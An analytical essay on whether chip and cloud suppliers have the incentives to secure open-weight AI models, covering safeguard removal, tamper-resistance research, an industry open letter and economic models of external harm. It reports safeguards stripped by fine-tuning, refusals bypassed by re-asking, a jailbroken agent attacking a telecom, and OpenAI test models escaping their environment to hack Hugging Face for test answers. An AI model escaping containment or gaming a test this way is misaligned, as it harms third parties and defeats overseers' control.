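# Whether compute suppliers have the right incentives to look after the security of open-weight AI models

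## Open-weight models, their security problems and the companies that sell computing power

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents consist mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's systems, and users reach it through a service that the developer controls.

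In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that an organisation can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to the developer, adapt the model to its own tasks and count on nobody changing or retiring it. Safety researchers can also study the model's internal workings. The weights are usually free, but the user still has to pay for computing power.

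Compute suppliers, the companies that sell or rent out AI chips, have become leading advocates of open weights. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, co-wrote an open letter supporting them in July 2026. Two months later, he announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the site where developers share more than 3 million models. Suppliers now also write security standards for open-weight models. Whether their commercial interests suit them to that work depends a good deal on what "security" means.

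### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the file.

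A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that runs its model as a service can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Attackers still use such services. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude for reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026). But Anthropic was in a position to notice the misuse, which nobody is when a model runs on a user's own machine.

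Anyone who holds a model's weights can also disable its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a user can leave them off. Others are in the weights themselves, where the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing those takes either fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, or a direct edit to the weights. An attacker doesn't need to know how to do either, because altered models are available to download. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed in July 2026. Not everyone who downloads one means harm, and the developer of one popular removal tool regards the safeguards as censorship.

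How much this matters depends on what the models can do. AISI tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in mid-2026 and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models could do against well-defended targets. The strongest model in AISI's test was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly found it as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier.

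Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further. It completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged its safeguards weak but acknowledged that the same abilities help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so their verdict deserves some caution. But it fits what AISI, which doesn't sell models, found in earlier open-weight models.

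Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones, and warn that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

### Protections that exist and problems that remain

Some protections still work, at least in part, after a model's weights are published. Casper and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities, non-profits, companies and AISI, sort these protections into five groups and list 16 unsolved problems across the groups.

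A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. One filter from 2025 used less than 1% as much computing power as training and substantially cut a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though it also removed many harmless documents. A different filter had little effect on gpt-oss. The method seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. Nobody knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that hasn't learned a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies the relevant text.

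Another approach is to train the model to resist tampering, or to "unlearn" information from its earlier training. The best of these defences hold for several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams attack them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. Defences that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

Testing has also fallen behind. A realistic test of an open-weight model has to cover what the model can do after somebody has tampered with it. There is no agreed method for such tests, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

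Developers can also open up access in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. More elaborate schemes keep part of the model on the developer's server or lock the model to particular secure hardware. Of the protections listed, hardware locking would most obviously need a chip maker's help. Casper and colleagues doubt it could ever be useful outside niche applications because it requires specialised equipment that many developers could not afford.

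The remaining tools are meant to trace where a model came from and what has happened to it since. Hidden marks in a model's output can vanish when someone compresses the model, fine-tunes it or merges it with another. Tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still lists reliable unlearning and tracing tools as research problems.

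Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 models had the most downloads on Hugging Face. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or curating data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. The documentation for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano had a paragraph on data and nothing on the other measures. The researchers note that developers may have taken measures they did not report. NVIDIA has also published NemoGuard, a set of guardrail tools that can run alongside a model, but users can leave them out. The researchers attribute the state of the field partly to economics, because private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open weights.

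### Three kinds of security

People who talk about securing open-weight models may have quite different jobs in mind, and the jobs protect different people.

File integrity is assurance that a downloaded model is exactly the one its developer published. Failures are common enough to worry about. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the research group malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two of them carried a program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. The usual remedy is a digital signature, which lets users confirm who issued a file and that it has not changed since. A signature cannot show that the issuer is honest, so it helps only users who check that the file comes from a developer they have reason to trust.

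Deployer security means protecting the organisation that runs a model, along with its data and systems. A company can have a genuine model and still lose customer records if an intruder gets into the server or a document containing malicious instructions causes the model to send them out. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, argues that many organisations adopt open-weight models for their low cost and privacy without dealing with the risks.

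Misuse prevention is protection of everyone else from people who use a model to do harm.

Suppose a criminal gang downloads a capable open-weight model to help it break into a hospital's computer systems. The gang checks that the developer's signature is valid, then installs the model on an up-to-date server with encrypted storage and strict access controls. The server's chip supplies an attestation, a cryptographic report that proves which hardware and software are running. The gang has met the standards of file integrity and deployer security, but none of these measures prevents the attack. The signature check protects the gang from using a tampered model, and the encryption may keep the police from reading the logs. If the model refuses to help, the gang can fine-tune the refusals away. The model will then no longer match its signature, but the gang can ignore the mismatch because it made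 the change itself.

The hospital is invented, but similar attacks happen. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* that an AI agent spent two weeks attacking a European telecoms company. The agent was built on a DeepSeek model that its operators had jailbroken (talked or tricked out of its refusals). The victim had neither supplied the model nor chosen to run it. This is external harm, meaning harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and so is not reflected in the price. A company that runs a model has its own reasons to pay for genuine files and a safe server, but much weaker reasons to pay for protecting strangers.

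### Who the compute suppliers are

Chip designers sell the processors on which AI models train and run. NVIDIA is the largest, and AMD and Intel compete with it. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They buy AI chips in bulk, rent out access to them, and often design their own, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave also rent out computing power, mostly on chips bought from NVIDIA. Huawei spans both categories because it designs and sells the Ascend line of AI chips and also runs a cloud business.

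Several of these companies develop models themselves. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, Microsoft publishes Phi, and Alibaba, a large cloud company in China, publishes Qwen. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Amazon's Nova models are closed, while Huawei has opened some of its Pangu models. AMD and Intel develop models only as a sideline. A strict standard could reduce a supplier's chip or cloud sales and, if the supplier also publishes models, limit its freedom to release them.

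What a supplier could do about misuse depends on what it sells. A chip designer that sells a processor outright is in a similar position to a developer that has published weights, because other people now have the product. A cloud company can close a customer's account, although it may have no easy way to tell what a rented machine is doing. A site that hosts model files can take them down, which stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Hugging Face has used this power unevenly. Stokel-Walker found that it had removed one model marketed for offensive hacking but left up others with similar descriptions. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a company that sells chips will make those decisions.

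### Four tests of stewardship

Governments and companies have not agreed on when or how developers should release advanced models openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard. That leaves room for whoever is willing to write one. Stewardship means taking continuing responsibility for the security of models, including when this costs the steward money, and four questions help to tell it apart from ordinary product support:

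1. Scope: does the standard cover external harm?
2. Cost: could it ever require its author to give up a sale or a release?
3. Reach: does it bind those who would rather not join?
4. Checking: can outsiders verify compliance?

A standard for signing model files can work very well and still do nothing to prevent misuse. It is still worth having, and would have helped some of the people who downloaded the poisoned models. It becomes a problem when its author presents it as an answer to concerns about people using models for hacking or biological weapons.

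What a company would give up for security is the hardest of the four to judge from a document, because a promise requires no sacrifice until a case comes up. Z.ai's two-week delay of a release for security is a modest example. A stronger rule would specify which test result blocks release of the weights entirely, or which customers a supplier must turn away.

The number of developers who follow a voluntary standard matters more for open-weight models than for most products, because attackers need only one careless release. If nine developers hold back a dangerous model and the tenth publishes a similar one, attackers will use the published model. The people who strip safeguards from models and upload the results are also unlikely to sign up to an industry code. A voluntary standard may improve its members' conduct, but it needs outside pressure to affect anyone else.

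The survey of model documentation shows how little an outsider can currently check. A reader of NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-Nano, or of Google's on Gemma, cannot tell whether the company tested for tampering without reporting it or never ran the tests. Anyone can download the weights and run tests themselves, which is an advantage open models have over closed ones. Yet some major open-weight developers have legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith testing of their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note, and training data usually stays private.

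## The case that suppliers' incentives fit

The case for compute suppliers as stewards combines the claim that open weights make the world more secure with the claim that companies selling computing power have good commercial reasons to keep open-weight models secure. The first claim has had far more publicity, mostly through an open letter of July 2026.

### The letter and its signatories

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) lists organisations as signatories and no individual authors. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft "shepherded" it, while Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, described NVIDIA and Microsoft as leading the coalition together. The 25 original signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Dell and IBM; developers of open-weight models such as Meta and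 Mistral; several investors; the security firm CrowdStrike; and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the 25 sold access to a leading-edge closed model.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed the letter over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. The list on Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* includes AMD, Intel, Amazon and CoreWeave, so most of the big American compute suppliers have signed.

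The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they don't think these risks justify a ban. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams can find and fix flaws in a model they can all examine. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

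The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Wider access to computing power would also help many signatories' sales. They make no commitments of their own, such as which tests they would run before a release or what result would stop it.

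One passage, which surprised Willison, defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want governments to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The subject was sensitive that week because a White House adviser had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an American model to build its new open-weight model, Kimi K3, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Distillation appeals to a chip company because it makes capable models cheaper to produce, and all of them need chips to run.

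### Why a supplier might care about security

The letter's argument for open weights doesn't depend on who writes the security standards. The argument for suppliers in particular starts with their customers. A bank won't build its customer service on a model that might leak account details, so a company that hopes to sell chips to the bank for running open-weight models has to help make those models trustworthy.

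There is decent evidence that customers worry about the security of open models. For *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It*, Rosenbush and Bousquette spoke to companies at NVIDIA's conference in March 2026. Leaders from Capital One, ServiceNow and CrowdStrike liked that open models were cheap and customisable, but were struggling to make them secure. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer feared that a Chinese model might contain a back door. Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, expected NVIDIA's support for open models to improve security and governance, and saw that support as a way to "drive more adoption, which drives more demand for chips".

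Supporters add that openness earns trust. According to Briski in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, the investor Anjney Midha told a panel at the same conference that "it's much easier to trust an open system". In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation attributes the success of open-source software to the fact that anyone can inspect it, but accepts that openness alone doesn't guarantee trust.

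Customer trust is a strong reason for a supplier to invest in file integrity and deployer security, but a weak one to invest in misuse prevention. A customer such as a bank gains little from protecting strangers, and its own security team may find the safeguards a nuisance.

A second attraction of suppliers is that they sell to everybody. NVIDIA counts all the major cloud providers and AI model makers among its customers, and Huang boasted in NVIDIA's results for early 2026 that its platform "powers every frontier and open source model". A developer that writes security rules might be tempted to write them so that its rivals' models fail. NVIDIA would gain less from that, since it sells to the rivals too. Huang has also been willing to annoy large customers. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argued that Americans should be free to use excellent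 Chinese models, although Axios counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies lobbying against them. (Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.)

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an economic reason to want such a counterweight. A company that earns money from hosted access to a closed model keeps that money whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and it doesn't bear the harm to defenders who lack access. It may therefore restrict access more than is good for society. Commey also describes the reverse error, in which a company releases too freely because it gains from wide adoption while others are harmed by misuse. Selling to every developer makes a supplier less likely to favour one of them, but the supplier still has an interest in how many models get released.

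Suppliers can also take a long view. In an interview that Lockwood quotes in *From Jensen Huang*, Huang called the installed base of machines "the single most important part of an architecture", because developers want their software to reach many people. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) links the spread of open models to growing demand for AI infrastructure. Economists call two products complements when making one cheaper or better raises demand for the other, as free models may do for chips. If a run of poisoned or leaky models put businesses off open weights, NVIDIA could lose sales for years. That gives it a reason to fix problems that a small developer, already busy with its next model, might leave. Here too, though, businesses are put off mainly by harm to themselves rather than to others.

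Of the suppliers' incentives, fear of regulation is the one that applies directly to misuse. NVIDIA has warned investors, in risk factors that TipRanks reproduces, that worries about the risks of AI have led to restrictions on products that enable it, and may lead to more. If an attack with an open-weight model caused Congress to restrict chip sales, the supplier would lose revenue because of harm done to others. The threat is credible, since in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Anthropic could withdraw those models because they were closed. Once a model's weights are published, the government has fewer things it can regulate, and chips are one of them.

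It is hard to say how much care this fear produces. A crackdown would probably affect careful and careless suppliers alike, so no company gets the full benefit of its own caution. A company can also reduce the risk by talking to politicians. Huang met two senators in Washington on 28 July and told reporters that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). One of the senators, Mark Warner, said that Huang had made a compelling argument.

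Finally, the large suppliers have the means to do the work. More than half of NVIDIA's engineers work on software. Briski, who works for NVIDIA, reported that by March 2026 the company was the largest organisation on Hugging Face, with nearly 4,000 team members there, and that users had downloaded its Nemotron models more than 45 million times. If NVIDIA built signature checks into its software, they would reach many developers who would never set them up themselves. NVIDIA could also spread default safeguards against misuse this way, but it would do so only if it wanted to prevent misuse.

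### The Hugging Face incident

Supporters of open weights can cite a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems over several days and gained access to some datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, which meant submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

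The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The model did in hours what would usually take days, and no attacker data or credentials had to leave the company. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

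NVIDIA emphasised the story when it launched an industry group for open security tools. It argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most". The Linux Foundation went further and wrote that Hugging Face could analyse and fix the problem only because it had open models. Hugging Face itself claimed less. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Nobody has repeated the analysis with other models under matched conditions, so GLM-5.2's contribution to the outcome remains unmeasured, as Commey notes.

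OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was one of its own systems. The company said it had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their safeguards turned down. The models had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

This helps the suppliers' case in one way, because a closed developer's models did the damage and an open-weight model helped investigate it. That fits the signatories' point that closed models can fail too.

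But the models had reduced safeguards when they attacked, and anyone can reduce the safeguards of an open-weight model. OpenAI could also deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards and stop its researchers from using it. Those steps would have achieved little if the weights had been public.

There are also ways to help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or a model that responders host themselves but that need not be public. The incident is therefore good evidence that a defender under attack needs a capable model that won't refuse to help, but much weaker evidence that everyone else should have the same model. It also concerned deployer security, since Hugging Face was protecting its own systems.

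### Does wide access help defenders more?

The suppliers' argument also covers misuse prevention only if wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that the opposite was at least as likely, Forlini reported. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, partly because they need only one successful exploit while defenders have to guard against all of them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also judges that AI agents seem mainly to help attackers, but warns that those who control access to closed models can unfairly shut people out.

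Commey uses a mathematical model to examine who is delayed when a developer withholds an AI system. The model has three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations. If the system stays closed, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal one, buy access through an intermediary, use a rival's release or distil the closed model. Each of these two groups finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative starting values give sophisticated attackers a rate of 0.95, or a wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders 0.70, or about 1.43 years.

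A group that already has a substitute gains nothing from release. If the system would add q to the abilities of a group without a substitute, releasing it today adds an average of q × e^(−λt) at time t compared with withholding it, where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. With Commey's starting rates and the same q for both groups, release adds about 0.50q to defenders after one year and 0.39q to sophisticated attackers. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so release gives them nearly all of q.

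Harm depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do:

gap = starting gap + attackers' gain − defenders' gain

The defenders' gain includes a bonus for the number and variety of participants, because they look after different software in different places. Harm rises faster as the gap widens, and opportunistic misuse adds further harm. Social welfare is the benefit of access minus this harm, added up over time with later years counting for less. It also includes a one-off deduction for losses that occur because the weights can't be recalled.

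Commey compares four release policies, first at the starting values and then across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare at starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

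Some form of release is best in more than four-fifths of the combinations. This gives the letter's signatories only limited support, because the shares are not probabilities and they change a great deal with the assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the range of inputs and in 32.3% when he widens it. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, such as how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones doesn't provide these measurements, since a comparable model can exist for some time before a particular attacker or hospital can use it.

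The model is more useful for showing when release helps. Release helps when sophisticated attackers would soon get an equivalent AI model anyway, and when many independent defenders add real protection and put it in place quickly. As the assumed contribution of wider participation to defence rises from the bottom to the top of its range, the share of combinations in which open weights with safeguards are the best option rises from 26.8% to 60.4%.

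Release does badly when it enables a lot of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access is the best policy in 2.5% of combinations when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Enough misuse can make controlled access the better policy no matter how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Release can also favour attackers if the system is much more useful for attack than for defence, even when defenders are slower to find substitutes.

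The signatories defend open weights in general, but the model treats releases with and without safeguards very differently. Sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some casual attackers, which is often worth the inconvenience to legitimate users. Giving defenders a head start can also help if it is long enough for them to use. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3. With Commey's formula and starting values, that gives a defender only about a 9% chance of having protection in place before the public release and before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute.

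Compute suppliers could improve some of these conditions and make money doing it. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so many defenders who can download the model can't use it. Cheaper computing power would help hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and providing it would suit the suppliers. But the victims of opportunistic misuse are mostly not the supplier's customers, so a supplier's main commercial reason to reduce it is fear of regulation. In Commey's model, opportunistic misuse is one of the factors that can determine whether release does more good than harm.

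## The case that suppliers' incentives do not fit

Most victims of the misuse of open-weight models never buy anything from a chip company. If a supplier profits when these models spread, and people who aren't its customers bear most of the harm, it may support releases that do more harm than good. Economists of computer security were describing the same problem in other products 25 years ago.

### When somebody else bears the loss

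Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

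Many victims of insecure computers have no dealings with the people who could protect them. In an example Anderson borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, someone might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), likened insecure machines to air pollution, since the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. Similarly, a company that runs an open-weight model has more reason to pay for deployer security, which protects the company itself, than for misuse prevention, which protects others.

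Anderson also offered an explanation for the poor security of platforms, meaning products such as Windows that other companies build on. A platform becomes more useful as more developers write software for it, so its seller has to win developers over early. Compulsory security makes developers' work harder and the platform less attractive to them. A seller racing for the market therefore has good reason to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson and Moore add that once sellers have captured a market, they often build in excessive security to lock in their customers.

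Computer chips can be platforms too. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) treats Intel, ARM and AMD processors as competing platforms, much like Windows and Apple's operating systems. Huang's remarks about the importance of an installed base follow the same logic. NVIDIA still has reasons to attract developers, even though it already leads its market and might be expected to have reached the lock-in stage. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on NVIDIA, partly by building their own chips, and that users of open models could become its main customers over time. Rules that made such models harder to release would make that less likely.

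### A model of external harm

Some simple arithmetic shows when a supplier's interests part from society's. Suppose a supplier has to decide whether to support the release of an open-weight model, either by publishing the model itself or by writing a standard that allows others to publish it. Four quantities matter, and the first three are measured against what would happen without the release:

- M is the extra profit the supplier makes from selling computing power.
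- U is the benefit to users, after they have paid for the computing power.
- H is the expected external harm. A 10% chance of a $50 billion loss counts as $5 billion.
- s is the share of H that the supplier ends up bearing, for example through lawsuits, lost business or new regulation.

The supplier gains if M > sH.

Society gains if M + U > H.

In an invented example, M is $2 billion, U is $1 billion, H is $5 billion and s is 4%. The supplier bears $0.2 billion of the harm and ends up $1.8 billion better off. Society gains $3 billion and loses $5 billion, so it ends up $2 billion worse off. The supplier would oppose the release only if it bore more than 40% of the harm, because that would exceed its extra profit. If M, U and s stay the same, the supplier wants a release that leaves society worse off whenever H is between $3 billion and $50 billion.

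In practice, a supplier will more often decide whether to pay for a safeguard than whether to oppose a release. The table uses the same invented figures and adds the most the supplier would pay for a safeguard that prevents $1 billion of harm.

| Supplier's share of harm (s) | Supplier's gain from release | Society's gain from release | Most the supplier would pay for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
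| 4% | $1.8 billion | −$2 billion | $40 million |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | −$2 billion | $100 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | −$2 billion | $200 million |
| 40% | $0 | −$2 billion | $400 million |
| 60% | −$1 billion | −$2 billion | $600 million |

Society's result is the same in every row because s only determines who bears the loss. This is strictly true only of compensation, which moves money from the supplier to the victims. Sales that the supplier loses through a bad reputation may be a further loss to society, but they affect the supplier's choice in the same way. A rise in s from 4% to 10% wouldn't make the supplier oppose the release, but it would make some safeguards worth buying. The cost of a safeguard includes any sales it puts off, so even one that is cheap to build may be too expensive.

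A supplier can also be too cautious, because it ignores the benefit to users. Suppose a small model needs so few chips that M is only $0.1 billion, while U is $10 billion, H is $5 billion and s is still 4%. The supplier would lose $0.1 billion from a release that left society $5.1 billion better off.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI model, though there is evidence that M is above zero. In its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, NVIDIA told investors that demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide". It warned that restrictions on its support for such models, including Chinese ones, could have a material effect on its business. H is much less certain. A release adds less harm, and less profit, if another developer would soon publish an equivalent model anyway. If H is smaller than M + U, the supplier and society both gain. The argument therefore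 gives no reason to think that any particular release is harmful, but it does imply that a supplier's support is weak evidence that the release is safe.

NVIDIA's pay scheme gives its managers much the same incentives as the company has in the model. According to the *2026 Annual Report*, the performance-based pay of its top executives depended on revenue, operating income and shareholder return. The board's compensation committee wrote that it had built this part of their pay "solely around NVIDIA's financial performance goals". Many companies pay their executives this way, but it means extra chip sales raise an executive's pay directly, while harm to strangers lowers it only if the harm costs NVIDIA money.

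### What to expect from supplier-led standards

The value of s depends on the kind of failure. It is fairly high for poisoned files and leaked records, as the argument from customer trust implies, because these hurt the supplier's own customers. When a criminal uses a model against a hospital, the supplier may lose nothing, and may even have sold the criminal the computing power. If suppliers follow their commercial interests, the standards they write will probably be strong on file integrity and deployer security and weak on misuse prevention.

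Security measures also spread more easily when each adopter benefits immediately, whatever others do. Anderson and Moore illustrated this by comparing SSH and IPsec, two protocols for secure connections, with more secure versions of the internet's basic addressing and routing systems. Companies adopted SSH and IPsec one at a time, whereas the new addressing and routing protocols needed many organisations to move together and were still struggling in 2006. Like SSH, a signature check on a model file benefits a company that adopts it alone. But a developer that tests how dangerous its model becomes after tampering mostly protects other people and gets little in return.

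Anderson and Moore also distinguish security that depends on everyone's combined effort from security that depends on the least careful participant. Testing software for flaws often depends on combined effort, so it improves as more people join in. Security that depends on the least careful participant gets worse as more people join, because each newcomer may be the careless one. The signatories of the July letter have good reason to argue that many teams can find more flaws in an open model than a few can. But preventing misuse depends on the least careful developer of a capable model, so a larger and more varied group of developers can make misuse harder to prevent.

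Weak rules on misuse wouldn't by themselves prove that suppliers' incentives are to blame. Preventing misuse is also the most technically difficult of the three jobs, as Casper and colleagues' long list of unsolved problems shows, and even someone writing a standard purely in the public interest might leave out measures that don't work yet. A better test is whether the standard includes measures developers can already take. They can test a model after tampering with it, release it in stages and announce in advance which test results would stop publication. If supplier-led standards leave out even these, technical difficulty is a poor excuse. A standard that required its author to give up a profitable release would count against the prediction.

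### Who makes this argument

Plenty of people have noticed that suppliers profit from open weights. Axios reported in July 2026 that a company's source of income is a useful clue to where it stands on open weights, and that for sellers of chips and other hardware it is "the more models the merrier". The analyst firm theCUBE Research warned its readers not to "confuse a vendor's generosity with a vendor's incentive". Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees a defensive benefit for NVIDIA as well. If many companies train and run models, none of them may be strong enough to develop its own chips. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately leaves Google out of his discussion.)

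Axios' rule has exceptions. Its article *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they still depend on selling closed models. There are possible commercial reasons for this, since Google also rents out computing power, and Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. But one can find a commercial reason for almost any position after the fact. The rule fits the original 25 signatories better than it fits the longer list, because none of the 25 sold a leading closed model.

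Most of these writers argue only that suppliers profit. Few ask who bears the harm, and fewer still ask what this means for a supplier that writes security standards. Commey observes that a company may release models too freely when others suffer from misuse, but he is writing about developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the letter's claims about safeguards and defenders in his reply, but does not raise the suppliers' motives. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have "remained quietly neutral" in the dispute, as he has himself. The full argument therefore rests on theory from other industries and on reporting about who profits, with little direct study of AI chip companies.

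### Can the supplier's share of the harm rise?

A defender of the suppliers could accept the arithmetic but argue that s is well above 4%. NVIDIA warns in its annual report that it may suffer brand damage or legal liability if it enables or offers AI products that prove controversial because of their effect on society. It adds that failure to deal with concerns about the responsible use of AI, "by us or others", could slow adoption. But companies list many risks in such reports, so these warnings show only that s is above zero.

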